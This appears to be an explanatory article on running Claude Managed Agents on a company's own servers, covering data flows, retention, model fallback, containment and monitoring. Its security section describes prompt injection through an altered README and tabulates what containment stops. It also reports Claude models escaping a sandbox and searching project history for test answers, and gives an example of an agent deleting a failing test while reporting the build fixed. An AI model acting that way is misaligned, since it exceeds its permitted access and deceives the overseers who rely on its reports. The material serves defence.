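By default, if a safety filter declines a request, Anthropic's API passes it to another Claude model, which Anthropic chooses and which may be less capable. Vonk found that nothing alerts the customer to the switch, which appears only in the session history. This could confuse a team that is comparing models or investigating why an agent suddenly did worse. A team that doesn't want the substitution can turn it off with `inference.model_fallback: false`.

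### Whether a gateway can lead to other models

The gateway option appears to be another route to Claude rather than a way to use Anthropic's harness with any model. Anthropic's announcement refers to choosing where "requests to Claude" go. Vonk describes the gateway as standing in front of one of the four named providers, and concludes that the customer still depends on one vendor for the model. KIberblick's comparison describes the provider as freely chosen, but the services it goes on to name all run Claude.

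Since the gateway is the customer's own program, an engineer could probably make it translate the requests for another company's model. Neither Vonk nor KIberblick describes this as a supported use, and a harness tuned to Claude may work badly with a different model. The Decoder wrote in May that Managed Agents had nothing to offer companies that wanted to control how the model itself runs, and the November beta did not change that.

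A gateway can also log model requests, block some of them, or keep the provider's key in one place, but it can't freely alter what passes through. Claude's replies can include thinking blocks, which carry its reasoning forward when the harness sends them back with the next request. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic's API returns an error if the instructions, the tools or an earlier message have changed since Claude produced the block. So a gateway that masks people's names has to mask each name the same way every time, or the session could fail partway through.

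Anthropic also restricts the thinking blocks of some newer models to the account that produced them and any accounts linked to it. If a gateway splits one session's requests between two unlinked accounts to stay within their rate limits, the API for Claude Sonnet 5.5 drops the other account's blocks without returning an error. Claude then answers without the reasoning in those blocks. It seems safer to keep each session on one account.

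### Who runs each part

The table compares the three arrangements for customers who get the first two directly from Anthropic.

| Part | Hosted service | Self-hosted sandboxes | Self-hosted Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Anthropic | Customer, or a sandbox company that the customer pays | Customer |
| Harness | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer, in its own database |
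| Credentials | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic; the customer holds those that its own proxy adds | Customer |
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft |

The customer now runs the harness and holds most of the credentials, because the harness uses them to call the MCP servers.

### What a team can take along

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026) reports that teams can keep the same integration points when they move an agent to their own installation. Vonk likewise writes that an existing agent doesn't need rewriting. KIberblick, however, reports that customers can't transfer existing agents and sessions and have to recreate everything on the new server.

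Both accounts can be right, because the first is about code and the second is about stored data. The new server has the same core API as the hosted service and works with the same SDKs (libraries for calling the API from various programming languages) and the same command-line tool, `ant`. A program written for the hosted service should work with the new server, except for any functions the server lacks. But agents' saved configurations stay at Anthropic, and agents have new IDs on the new server. Programs refer to agents by ID, so developers have to update the IDs as well as the server address.

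Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for September introduce `ant apply`, a command that creates agents, environments, skills and memory stores from files in a team's code repository. A team that already keeps such files should be able to recreate its agents quickly by running the command against its own server. It would probably have to start with a fresh lockfile, the file in which `ant` records what it has already created, because the old one refers to the agents at Anthropic. A team that set up its agents by hand in the Console first has to copy out every instruction and tool setting.

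Sessions are harder to replace. A team can download the full history of a hosted session as a record, but it can't continue the session on its own server. Work in progress has to finish in the hosted session or start again from a summary of what the agent has done. This hardly matters for a build repair that takes an hour, but it matters more for an agent that has worked with the same people for months and built up memories of their preferences. A team that has to recreate everything should copy those memories before it closes the hosted agent.

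The simplest way to move may be to run both versions for a while, with new tasks going to the company's own server and old sessions finishing at Anthropic.

### What the self-hosted version lacks

KIberblick lists several functions of the hosted service that the self-hosted release lacked on 13 November, and says there are others. Anthropic may add some of them during the beta.

**Cloud sandboxes** are the containers that Anthropic runs. A self-hosting team can't use them for a quick trial or send work to them when its own machines are full. The team needs a worker before an agent can run its first command, and enough workers for the busiest hour of the week.

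**Webhooks.** On the hosted service, Anthropic can notify a customer's program when a session goes idle, for instance because the agent has finished. The self-hosted release lacks these notices, so the program has to follow the session's event stream or keep checking the server. That is easy for one session but takes more code for a help desk with hundreds. The template in Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* relies on webhooks from Anthropic, so a team would have to adapt it before using it with its own server.

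**Scheduled deployments** start an agent at fixed times, such as 2 a.m. every night. This gap is the easiest to fill, because almost any company has a scheduler that can call the server's API. The replacement may need extra work, though, because a deployment on the hosted service can also apply a spending cap to each session it starts, which is useful when nobody is awake to stop a stuck agent.

Developers use the **Files API** to upload a file and refer to it in later requests. Without it, an application that accepts a spreadsheet from a user must itself copy the file into the sandbox and collect the agent's output.

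**Document skills.** Anthropic's ready-made skills give an agent instructions for working with Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files. An agent without them can still write code that produces a spreadsheet if the sandbox has a suitable library. But the team has to write and test its own instructions, and the first results will probably look worse.

**Work with several agents.** The self-hosted version restricts how agents work together, but KIberblick doesn't specify how. The hosted service has gained two functions of this kind since August. The advisor is a model at least as capable as the agent's own, which the agent can consult during a task. In a dynamic workflow, an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic's example is a review of hundreds of documents. A team that relies on either function should ask its account team about it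 before moving to the self-hosted version. For a document review, the team could also write its own program that starts one session per document and collects the answers, but its developers would then have to plan the division of work that the agent would have planned.

The hosted service's MCP servers, git hosts and web tools are available, but only after the customer has put them on an allowlist.

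These gaps should matter little for the jobs Anthropic is promoting the release for. When a build fails, for example, a company's build system can start a session with an API call, and the agent then mostly needs a shell, the code and access to the git host. The gaps matter more for office work. An agent that turns uploaded spreadsheets into a Word report every Monday would lose the schedule, the uploads and the Word skill, so a team with mostly such agents has good reason to wait.

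## What data stays with the customer and what still leaves

In a self-hosted installation, the session history stays in the customer's database, but model requests still leave the installation. KIberblick reports that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. Anthropic documents what stays and what leaves in *Data and access in self-hosted Claude Managed Agents*. Vonk recommends reading that page before the announcement because it covers the connections one at a time, as a security review would.

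### A build repair, step by step

A build turns source code into a working program and usually runs the tests. Suppose a company's nightly build fails because a new version of a date library no longer has a function that the billing code calls. The build system starts a session, and the agent looks for the cause.

| Step | Session history in the customer's database | What the model provider receives | What stays unless a tool returns it |
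|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The task | The task, the standing instructions and the tool schemas | The repository |
| Reading the log | Claude's request for the last 200 lines, and those lines | The 200 lines | The rest of the log |
| Opening files | Claude's search for the missing function, and the text of two source files | The search results and both files | All other files |
| Running the tests | The test command and its output | The output, with any data that a failing test prints | The test database |
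| Proposing a fix | The edit and Claude's explanation | Both, since Claude writes them at the provider | The credential for the git host |

The second and third columns are nearly the same. The database gives the customer a lasting record of the conversation, but almost all the text in that record has also been sent to the provider. The entries that exist only in the database are mostly bookkeeping, such as when each model request began.

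The last column depends on what the tools return. If Claude asks for the whole log instead of the last 200 lines, the whole log goes out. The log may also be more sensitive than the code, because build scripts sometimes print internal host names or access tokens. Cloudflare's *Coding agents* warns that traffic between such agents and their model providers can include API keys and customer data. Cloudflare sells a gateway that scans requests for such data and flags or blocks what it finds.

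A scanner like that is probably better at catching access tokens, which have a recognisable pattern, than trade secrets in ordinary code. Cloudflare's gateway is also run by another company, so a customer who wants fewer outsiders reading its requests would do better to run its own scanner. The customer could also clean the log before the agent opens it.

### Why more than the prompt leaves

With every request, the harness sends the whole conversation, which Vonk describes as the agent's entire working memory. In the `auth.ts` job, the prompt therefore includes more than the sentence or two that someone typed as the task.

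The repetition adds up quickly. Suppose the repair takes 30 model calls and each one adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request then contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the thirtieth 60,000. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,000 × (30 × 31 / 2) = 930,000 tokens.

The provider receives 60,000 tokens of distinct content, each sent an average of 15.5 times, ranging from 30 times for the task to once for the last test result.

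The smaller number matters more for confidentiality, because a provider learns nothing new from a second copy of the same file. The larger number mainly affects cost, but it also matters somewhat for retention, because the provider might keep each later request that repeats the file.

Context trimming reduces the repetition. If the harness sends only the ten latest additions, the first ten requests come to 110,000 tokens and the other twenty to 20,000 each, or 510,000 in total. Compaction gives a similar result. Suppose the harness asks Claude after the fifteenth call for a 2,000-token summary and continues from that:

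| Method | Distinct content | Total sent |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 60,000 tokens | 930,000 tokens |
| Ten latest additions only | 60,000 tokens | 510,000 tokens |
| One summary after call 15 | 62,000 tokens | 540,000 tokens |

Trimming cuts the total sent by more than 40% either way, but it doesn't reduce the distinct content sent, because a file has already reached the provider by the time the harness trims it. To send less of its code, a company has to make the tools return less.

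How much data leaves also depends on where the trimming happens. Anthropic's API has a feature called context editing, which clears old tool results as it processes a request. If the self-hosted server relies on this feature, it would still send the full conversation, but Claude would read less of it. Neither Vonk nor KIberblick specifies which method the server uses.

With another feature, message threads, Anthropic holds the conversation in memory between requests, so the customer presumably has to send only what is new. That would bring the total in the example close to 60,000 tokens. But Anthropic keeps the encrypted conversation for up to an hour after its last use, and a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement doesn't cover this retention.

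The check on thinking blocks that limits what a gateway can alter also makes it harder for a customer to write its own trimming rules. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a change to the earlier conversation invalidates every thinking block after it, and the developer can choose whether the API then rejects the request or drops those blocks. If the harness deletes a build log from an early message to save space, Claude could lose its reasoning from every later step. The API enforces this check by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026.

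### The identifiers attached to each request

When Anthropic's API is the model provider, the server attaches a session ID, an agent ID and an environment ID to every model request. Vonk reports that an ID contains no name or content but does encode when the customer's server created it. Anthropic can use the IDs to attribute usage to a particular session, agent or environment. No setting turns them off, but the server doesn't send them to any other provider.

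Anthropic probably learns little from the session ID that it couldn't work out anyway, because each request in a session includes the text of the one before. It could learn more from the agent ID, which links sessions that have no text in common. Over several months, Anthropic could count how often the company's build-repair agent starts work and roughly estimate how often the company's builds fail. The creation times would show when the company set up each agent.

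This reveals little compared with the source code in the same request, but it may matter more to a company with a ZDR agreement, because Anthropic defines ZDR in terms of prompts and responses, and an ID is neither. Such a company should ask how long Anthropic keeps the IDs, or use another provider if it doesn't want to send them.

### Zero data retention

Before November, Anthropic's ZDR agreements could not cover any part of Managed Agents. ZDR works for services where Anthropic can answer a request and then keep nothing. The hosted service can't work that way because its harness depends on session history stored by Anthropic.

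Once the history is in the customer's database, Anthropic no longer has to store anything between requests. Each model request is an ordinary Messages API call, and any ZDR agreement the customer already has covers it. In the build repair, Anthropic would still receive the log lines and source files with every request, but would not store them after answering. The transcript would stay in the company's database until the company deleted it.

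Self-hosting doesn't create a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, and a customer without one falls under Anthropic's standard retention policy. Anthropic enables ZDR for each organisation (its term for a customer's API account) individually. If a company opens a new organisation to track its agents' spending separately, Anthropic has to enable ZDR there too. The agreement covers only requests for which Anthropic is the data processor. On Amazon Bedrock, and in the version of Claude that Google manages, the customer has to check the cloud company's retention terms.

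ZDR doesn't cover some features even with an agreement in place, and the API usually accepts requests that use them without a warning. For instance, when Claude runs code in Anthropic's own containers, Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days. The latest versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools use such code to filter their results, so ZDR doesn't cover them by default. A developer who calls these tools through the Messages API can turn the filtering off with `"allowed_callers": ["direct"]`. A self-hosting customer with a ZDR agreement should check which version of the tools its server uses before letting an agent search the web.

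The choice of model matters too, since the Fable and Mythos models require 30-day retention unless the customer has a special arrangement with Anthropic.

Anthropic may also keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. For an agent, this could cover a lot of text. For example, the 25th request of the build repair contains the conversation so far, so flagging it could cover the log and both source files.

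The November change did not extend to health data. HIPAA readiness, Anthropic's arrangement for organisations that handle US patient records, covers many ordinary Messages API calls but excludes Managed Agents in every form. A hospital that self-hosts the service therefore can't rely on that arrangement for the service's requests to Anthropic.

### The processing region

A customer can keep its database in any country, but that doesn't determine where Claude processes its requests. According to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, the company may by default route commercial customers' requests to the US, Australia and selected countries in Europe and Asia, but it stores data in the US.

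For customers who use Anthropic's API, Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two values for the `inference_geo` setting, neither of them specific to Europe. The default is `global`. The other, `us`, keeps the processing in the United States and costs 10% more. The API response includes where the model ran, so customers can check.

A company that needs its requests processed in Europe therefore has to use a cloud provider, as KIberblick points out. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Europe and the Asia-Pacific region as available through Amazon and Google, Canada through Amazon only, and the United States through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The page's table marks Microsoft in Europe as coming soon, but its FAQ already recommends that option, so a customer would have to ask Microsoft whether it is available.

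Opening a cloud account in Frankfurt does not by itself keep data there. A global endpoint sends each request wherever there is free capacity, while a regional endpoint keeps storage and processing within the chosen area and may cost more. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a Bedrock customer can keep requests in a single region, let them move between regions of one geography, or let them go anywhere. AWS suggests staying within one geography for rules such as the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and within a single region for stricter ones.

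On Bedrock, the model ID determines where requests are routed. An ID that starts with `global.` lets Bedrock route them to any region, so a wrong prefix in the server's configuration could send a European company's build logs to another continent. The team should recheck the prefix whenever it changes models, especially because not every model is available in every region.

KIberblick considers the release a good fit for companies that already use Claude in a European region of Bedrock or Google's cloud, because the agents can run in the same environment. The session history is then in Europe too, which the hosted service can't offer while Anthropic stores data only in the US. But Amazon and Google are US companies, so a customer concerned about US jurisdiction, not just where the data is stored, gains less from choosing a European region.

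### When another Claude model answers

By default, another Claude model on Anthropic's API takes over when a safety classifier, an automated check for requests that could cause harm, declines a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cyberattacks and biological harm among the categories checked, and warns that harmless work can also trigger a classifier. For example, a build repair might trigger one if the failing test checks whether a login form withstands a known attack.

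The API then gives the same conversation to a model that Anthropic recommends for that category. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can replace Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5 can replace Sonnet 5.5. If Anthropic recommends no replacement for a category, the refusal stands. The data doesn't go to another company, but the repair may be worse.

The customer gets no alert about the replacement, but the API response includes the name of the model that answered and a `fallback` block marking the point where one model took over from another. The customer's server receives this information, so a team could write a short program that checks finished sessions for answers from the wrong model.

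That program should compare model names instead of counting `fallback` blocks. After a switch, the API sends later requests from the same conversation directly to the replacement model for about an hour, and those answers contain no `fallback` block. If a classifier declines the eighth of the 30 calls, the replacement could write that answer and all 22 after it, but only the eighth would contain a block. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash of its earlier part and the replacement model's name, but not the text.

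With `inference.model_fallback: false`, the server gets the refusal instead, and the repair would probably stop until a person looks at it. This seems better for a team that has tested its agent on one model and wants to know when that model refuses. A team that mainly wants a working build by morning might accept an answer from an older model. The Messages API also lets developers name up to three replacement models, but neither Vonk nor KIberblick mentions this option for the self-hosted server.

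Customers of the cloud companies mostly don't face this choice. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its model-testing software, says the substitution has no effect on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services. Anthropic lists one exception, the version of Claude that Anthropic itself manages on Google's cloud.

### Whether the agents run "inside your security perimeter"

Anthropic titled its November announcement "Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter". Vonk objects that every model call leaves that perimeter and argues that the headline contradicts Anthropic's documentation.

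The title is accurate because the customer runs every part of the service except the model. Model requests go to a provider, as the text below the title states. Anthropic had less basis for similar language in May, when it still stored the transcripts.

Vonk is right about the data, since all the log lines and code that the agent read during the build repair went to the provider. An allowlist doesn't prevent this, because it limits where the agent can connect, not what the harness sends to the model. A manager who reads only the title could easily approve the service believing that source code never leaves the building. Vonk advises public bodies to record the distinction in their data protection impact assessment, which sets out a project's privacy risks.

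They also seem to mean different things by a perimeter. If it surrounds the machines a company controls, every model request crosses it unless Claude runs in the company's own data centre. But many companies already keep their code and databases with a cloud provider and count that provider as inside the perimeter. If such a company runs the server on Amazon's cloud and gets Claude through Bedrock, its requests go to a supplier that already holds its data.

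A company that installs the server on its own hardware and uses Anthropic's API cannot make that argument. Its history is stored on site, but each request sends part of that history to Anthropic.

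## How the agent's access is limited

Anthropic designed Managed Agents assuming that nobody can check every step of an agent that runs unattended, so it wants the limits built into the system. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's four principles: keeping the harness and the sandbox apart, keeping credentials out of the sandbox, restricting the network to an allowlist, and logging every step. Anthropic applies them to all three arrangements, but when the customer hosts everything, the customer's engineers have to make them work.

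The evidence for the premise comes from Claude Code, which at first asked users to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. The approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

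A blog post by Hyrax reports a later Anthropic experiment that tested attention more directly. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what it was measuring. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Tiredness explains only part of the problem, since they caught only about 17% even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

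Hyrax adds that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts. The difference may arise because plans give people more to disagree with. Still, a company that wants some human control over an overnight agent would probably get more from one careful review of the finished change than from dozens of approvals along the way.

Anthropic's answer is containment, which means limiting what the agent is able to do instead of watching what it does.

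### Keeping the harness and the sandbox apart

The April 2026 design put the agent loop, session history and stored credentials outside the sandbox. This addresses a common weakness of agent software. When the agent's code "lives right next to your credentials", as Anthropic puts it, one malicious package that the agent installs could read every key the agent uses.

With the separation in place, the same package can still do a lot of damage inside the sandbox, such as deleting the copy of the repository or making the tests report false results. But it can't read the stored keys or rewrite the session history, because neither is on that machine.

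On the hosted service, Anthropic maintains this boundary. A self-hosting customer gets the server and the worker as separate programs, but how well they are separated depends on the installation. Running both in one container, or leaving the database password where the worker can read it, removes much of the protection this design provides. If all the containers share one machine, code that broke out of the worker's container could end up on the same machine as the server. Putting the workers on their own machines would reduce that risk.

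### How an agent uses a credential it never sees

An agent often needs access to a system without needing to know the password. Suppose the build-repair agent wants to open a ticket in the company's tracker through an MCP server:

1. Claude returns a tool request with the title and text of the ticket. The request contains no credential.
2. The harness passes the request to a proxy outside the sandbox, which looks up the credential for that MCP server, for example in the customer's own secrets manager.
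3. The proxy attaches the credential and sends the request to the MCP server.
4. The tracker creates the ticket, and the result comes back with the ticket number but not the credential. The harness records the result and sends it to Claude.

The credential never enters the sandbox, so the agent's shell can't print it. It also never enters the conversation, so it isn't sent to the model provider with the next request.

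Keys for command-line programs are harder to protect because these programs run inside the sandbox and need a key there. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a hosted service that gives the sandbox a meaningless placeholder, which Anthropic replaces with the real key as the request leaves. The customer can limit the swap to certain hosts. If a malicious program sends the placeholder for a Notion key to any other host, that host receives only the placeholder. The customer can also limit the swap to the request's headers, where most services read the key. This is safer than allowing it in the body, which often contains text the agent has been working on.

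The method fails for some programs. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires a signature computed from the key, and a signature computed from the placeholder is invalid. Other programs exchange their key for a temporary token. The method replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make that exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

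Under the May arrangement, customers who want placeholders have to run their own proxy. For the November release, Anthropic promises protection for MCP tools and "supported API calls". Help Net Security advises checking any other service an agent uses before the agent goes live. An old internal database with its own login method might not be covered. Its password would then probably have to be in the sandbox, where the agent could read it and send it to the model provider by printing it.

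A company could avoid this by putting an MCP server in front of the database or by writing a proxy, though a home-made proxy adds its own risk. In Anthropic's experience across several products, widely used isolation software held up, and the flaws were in the parts its engineers wrote themselves, including a proxy.

The proxy also doesn't limit what a credential allows. An agent with a token that permits deleting tickets can delete them, even if it never sees the token, so a company still has to issue narrow credentials, such as ones that give read-only access to a database.

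### Which hosts the agent can reach

An allowlist limits where stolen data can go and where the agent can do damage. For an agent that fixes builds, Anthropic suggests the list might contain only the git host and the package registry.

In the hosted service, an environment with limited networking starts with no permitted hosts, and an entry for `example.com` doesn't cover `www.example.com`, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. When the service blocks a web request, the error includes the host's name, so a developer can see which entry is missing. Despite its name, the setting `allow_package_managers` lets the sandbox reach GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and several stores of container images as well as the package registries, and Anthropic can change which hosts the setting covers. A build-repair agent that needs one registry and one git host is better off with entries for those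 two instead of the setting.

A customer who hosts the sandbox enforces the limits in its own firewall. Its rules probably cover different traffic from the November release's allowlist for MCP servers, git hosts and web tools. The firewall can block a shell command's connection because it starts in the sandbox, but an MCP call goes out through the proxy. A firewall rule that covers only the workers would therefore not stop an agent from sending data through an MCP tool.

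Under the May arrangement, web search and web fetch run on Anthropic's servers, and the environment's network settings don't limit them. A developer has to restrict the domains in each tool's settings instead. A team that moves from that arrangement to its own server should check whether this still applies.

In three incidents disclosed in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment that left the models connected to the internet. One wrong firewall rule could likewise give a company's agent far more access than anyone intended. An engineer can easily check the rule by opening a shell in the sandbox and trying to reach a host that isn't on the list.

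### What the log can and can't do

A log of each tool call and its result limits how long a problem can go unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the problem by itself. For example, if the agent gets the build to pass by deleting the failing test and reports in its final message only that the build is fixed, the log still contains the command that deleted the test file.

Customers can export the log through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such records to monitoring tools. The log helps only if someone reads it, and the customer is responsible for doing so.

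Self-hosting also makes the log slightly weaker as evidence. The server only adds entries, but an administrator with full rights to the customer's database could presumably change them. Exporting a copy to a system with different administrators would make such changes easier to detect. The copy may contain whatever the tools returned, including source code, so it needs the same access rules as the code.

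### Prompt injection

An agent reads a lot of text written outside the company, such as web pages, error messages and third-party software documentation. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this text. The model receives the text in the same conversation as its task, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if they were part of the task.

In the build repair, the agent might open the date library's README to learn why a function has disappeared. An attacker who can edit that file can insert instructions for the agent. A company can't prevent this by inspecting the code of its GitHub connector, because the connector will deliver the altered README like any other file.

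Anthropic trains its models to resist this. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Newer models may do better, but a company can't rely on a model to resist every attack. Anthropic tells customers that "Model behavior is not a security control".

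The table shows what the four measures do if the README does deceive the agent.

| Hidden instruction | What stands in the way | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Send the billing code to an unknown server | The firewall blocks the host | Send the code to a host on the allowlist |
| Print the git host's token | The token isn't in the sandbox | Use the token through a permitted tool |
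| Erase the session history | The history is outside the sandbox | Erase the files in the sandbox |
| Add a security flaw to the billing code | None of the four measures | Make the change, which the log records |

Anthropic learned about the risk in the first row when outside researchers reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent. Data could leave through a host that belonged on the allowlist, because the filter was designed to check only the destination. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits everything the host lets a visitor do. If the host accepts uploads from anyone, the agent can upload files there. Anthropic fixed the problem in Cowork with a proxy that also checks whose credentials a request carries.

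A self-hosting company has a reason to run an internal git server or a private copy of the package registry, because an agent that can reach only the company's own hosts has fewer places to send data where an outsider could collect it.

The last row is harder to deal with because editing code is the agent's job, and a firewall can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one. The log doesn't help much either. Anthropic warns that after a successful injection it shows only "a successful, authorized API call". It would help more to give the agent a token that allows it to propose changes but not merge them, and to have a person review each proposal. Managed Agents can also hold a tool call until somebody approves it, but by default the hosted service lets shell commands run without approval.

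An agent can also misuse its access without any attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It writes that more capable models make fewer simple mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction nobody thought to write down. Limits outside the model therefore become more important as the models improve.

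### The shell has the worker's rights

According to KIberblick, Anthropic's documentation for the self-hosted release warns that the agent's shell is a real shell with the worker's rights. Isolation comes only from the container or virtual machine around it. The agent can read, change or connect to anything the worker's user account can.

Restrictions on other tools don't limit what the agent can do through the shell. For example, Anthropic's documentation for self-hosted sandboxes says that a customer can attach a memory store as read-only, which prevents the tools for writing and editing files from changing the copy in the sandbox. A shell command can still change it, and the agent will read the altered version later in the session. The original at Anthropic stays intact. If even the copy must not change, Anthropic advises turning the shell off and giving the agent no custom tool that can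 write to the sandbox.

Anthropic recommends standard security practices for the container: running the worker under an account without administrator rights, removing system privileges it doesn't need, and making the system files read-only. These matter more for an agent than for most programs because nobody knows in advance which commands it will run.

The hosted service may also isolate the agent more strongly than a customer's default setup would. The security company Pluto Security found that the hosted service's sandboxes use gVisor, a program that intercepts a container's requests to the operating system. An ordinary container passes those requests straight to the operating system it shares with the rest of the machine, so a customer who runs workers in ordinary containers could end up with weaker isolation than before the move. Adding gVisor, or giving each session its own virtual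 machine, would fix this but would reduce speed somewhat and take more work.

Each level of trust needs its own installation, presumably because the agents on one installation share its server and database. Prompt injection is a good reason to follow this rule even within one department. An agent that reads emails from strangers is much more exposed to it than one that prepares releases from reviewed code. If both run on the same installation and the email agent breaks out of its container, it may be able to reach the release agent's sessions and credentials.

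### Outside tests

In an independent review of the hosted service, Pluto Security judged the security architecture strong but found that users must actively configure it. It also criticised the developer access rules because one API key opened every agent, session and event log in a workspace. Another independent review, hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, also covers the version that Anthropic launched in April.

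Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a security test of the self-hosted version by early December 2026, when it had been in private beta for less than a month. Vonk could not measure what the server sends. Tests of the hosted service give some evidence about the design, but a self-hosted installation also depends on the customer's own containers, firewall and secrets manager. A company admitted to the beta would have to test those itself, for instance by trying to read a stored credential or open the session database from inside the sandbox.

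## Who maintains, monitors and pays for a self-hosted service

A company that runs its own Managed Agents server takes over work that Anthropic does for customers of the hosted service. KIberblick lists securing the server, database and sandboxes, installing updates, and spotting unusual use. Vonk adds logging and the rules for deleting old sessions, and calls the result "self-managing".

### Updates

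A security flaw stays in a self-hosted server until the customer installs a new version, as do outdated workarounds in the harness. The software company with ten clients has to update ten installations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* describes a recent case involving other software, N-able's N-central, which IT departments use to manage computers remotely. On 9 November 2026 a researcher published 33 alleged flaws in N-central and code for exploiting them. N-able took its hosted version offline that day, upgraded it and brought it back. Customers who ran N-central on their own servers had to keep them offline until they updated. Overnight, a security firm saw attempts to exploit N-central on its decoy servers.

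A Managed Agents server would be worth attacking too, because anyone who controlled it could probably start agents with access to the company's code. If a serious flaw appeared, a company that couldn't update quickly would have to switch its agents off.

The programs that call the server also need maintenance. On 21 October Anthropic released a new version of its API, along with SDKs that use it by default and contain other breaking changes. After the next such release, a new SDK might not work with the company's older server, so it seems wise to test the two together before developers upgrade.

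The customer chooses when to update the server, but not how long a provider supports a model's features. On 30 October, for example, Anthropic gave one month's notice that it would remove fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Deleting old sessions

According to Vonk, the server never deletes a session for being old. The hosted service also keeps sessions until the customer deletes them. But a self-hosting customer also has to manage its own database backups and any copies of the log in its monitoring tools.

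Session data is unlikely to fill the disk and so prompt anyone to delete it. The build repair in the earlier example produced 60,000 tokens of distinct text, or roughly 240 kilobytes at four characters per token. At 1,000 such sessions a month, the database would grow by about 3 gigabytes a year. It would also accumulate source code and whatever personal data the agents have read, and an intruder could copy all of it at once.

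Deleting sessions too early can also destroy records the company may need later. If someone finds a security flaw in the billing code in June, the January session in which an agent wrote that code may be the best record of how the flaw got there. A company might keep a session for a year if the agent changed code, and for a month if it only sorted alerts. The self-hosting team then has to write and schedule the job that deletes expired sessions.

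### How logs reach the customer's monitoring tools

Help Net Security notes that the OpenTelemetry export lets security teams see agent activity in the tools they already use. Anthropic describes exporting this data in more detail for the Agent SDK, and the self-hosted server probably works similarly.

Anthropic lists three kinds of records that the SDK exports. Traces show the steps of a run and how long each one took. Metrics are measurements such as the number of tokens used. Log events describe single actions. In the build repair, the records would probably travel like this:

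1. The agent runs the tests, and the server records the command and its result.
2. The server sends the record over the OpenTelemetry Protocol, a common format that many monitoring products accept.
3. A collector, which is a program that gathers such records, receives it and passes it on.
4. The monitoring tool stores the record and checks it against the company's alert rules.

The company has to write those rules. It could start with an alert for any session that uses ten times as many tokens as usual, which might mean that the agent is stuck. Another rule could match each sandbox connection that the firewall blocks with the command running at that moment, taken from the agent's log, because the two records together explain the event better than either does alone.

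Many companies use a monitoring service hosted by another company. If the records include tool results, exporting them there sends source code to one more outside company, even though the original history stays in the customer's database. The customer can avoid this by running a collector on its own network, provided that the monitoring tool is also on that network or the collector removes the tool results before sending the records out.

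Customers of the hosted service start with more monitoring tools than self-hosting teams do. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング*, the Japanese guide to session tracing, describes a timeline in the Claude Console that shows each session's events, tool calls and token use. Only developers and administrators can open the traces. The hosted service also records a session's running cost at list prices, and any budget, in a `session.usage` event. A self-hosting team should check whether its server produces the same event before building a cost alert on it.

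### Who can notice a misbehaving agent

What Anthropic can observe depends on the arrangement and, for a self-hosted server, on the model provider.

| Arrangement | What Anthropic can observe | What the customer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Model requests, session history, sandbox | Session history |
| Self-hosted sandboxes | Model requests, session history | Session history, sandbox, network traffic |
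| Self-hosted Managed Agents with Anthropic's API | Model requests and the IDs attached to them | Everything except the inside of the model |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents with Amazon Bedrock | Nothing that the server sends | Everything except the inside of the model |

Under the May arrangement, Anthropic can detect unusual patterns of use but can't know that someone has stolen a worker's key. If the customer suspects theft and revokes the key, it stops working at the worker's next call.

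Anthropic reportedly has no remote access to a self-hosted server or its logs, but it can still learn a lot from the model requests if the customer uses Anthropic's API. If an employee told an agent to break into another company's network, the instruction would reach Anthropic's safety classifiers much as before. But Anthropic wouldn't see which employee started the session, or what a program in the sandbox did without returning any output.

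Anthropic can also restrict or ban a customer based on what it sees. Since October, companies that resell access to Claude can tell Anthropic which of their customers each request is for, so a ban can apply to one of those customers instead of the reseller's whole organisation. This could matter to the software company with ten clients, since misuse by one client might otherwise stop the agents of all ten. The company should ask whether the self-hosted server can pass on this information.

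If the provider is a cloud company, the server doesn't contact Anthropic, according to Vonk. On Bedrock, Amazon processes the requests, so Amazon and the customer are responsible for noticing misuse. However, Anthropic is still the data processor for Microsoft Foundry and for one version of Claude on Google's cloud. That version launched on 22 October, and Google handles its access and billing. A company that wants to keep its requests away from Anthropic has to check which version it is buying.

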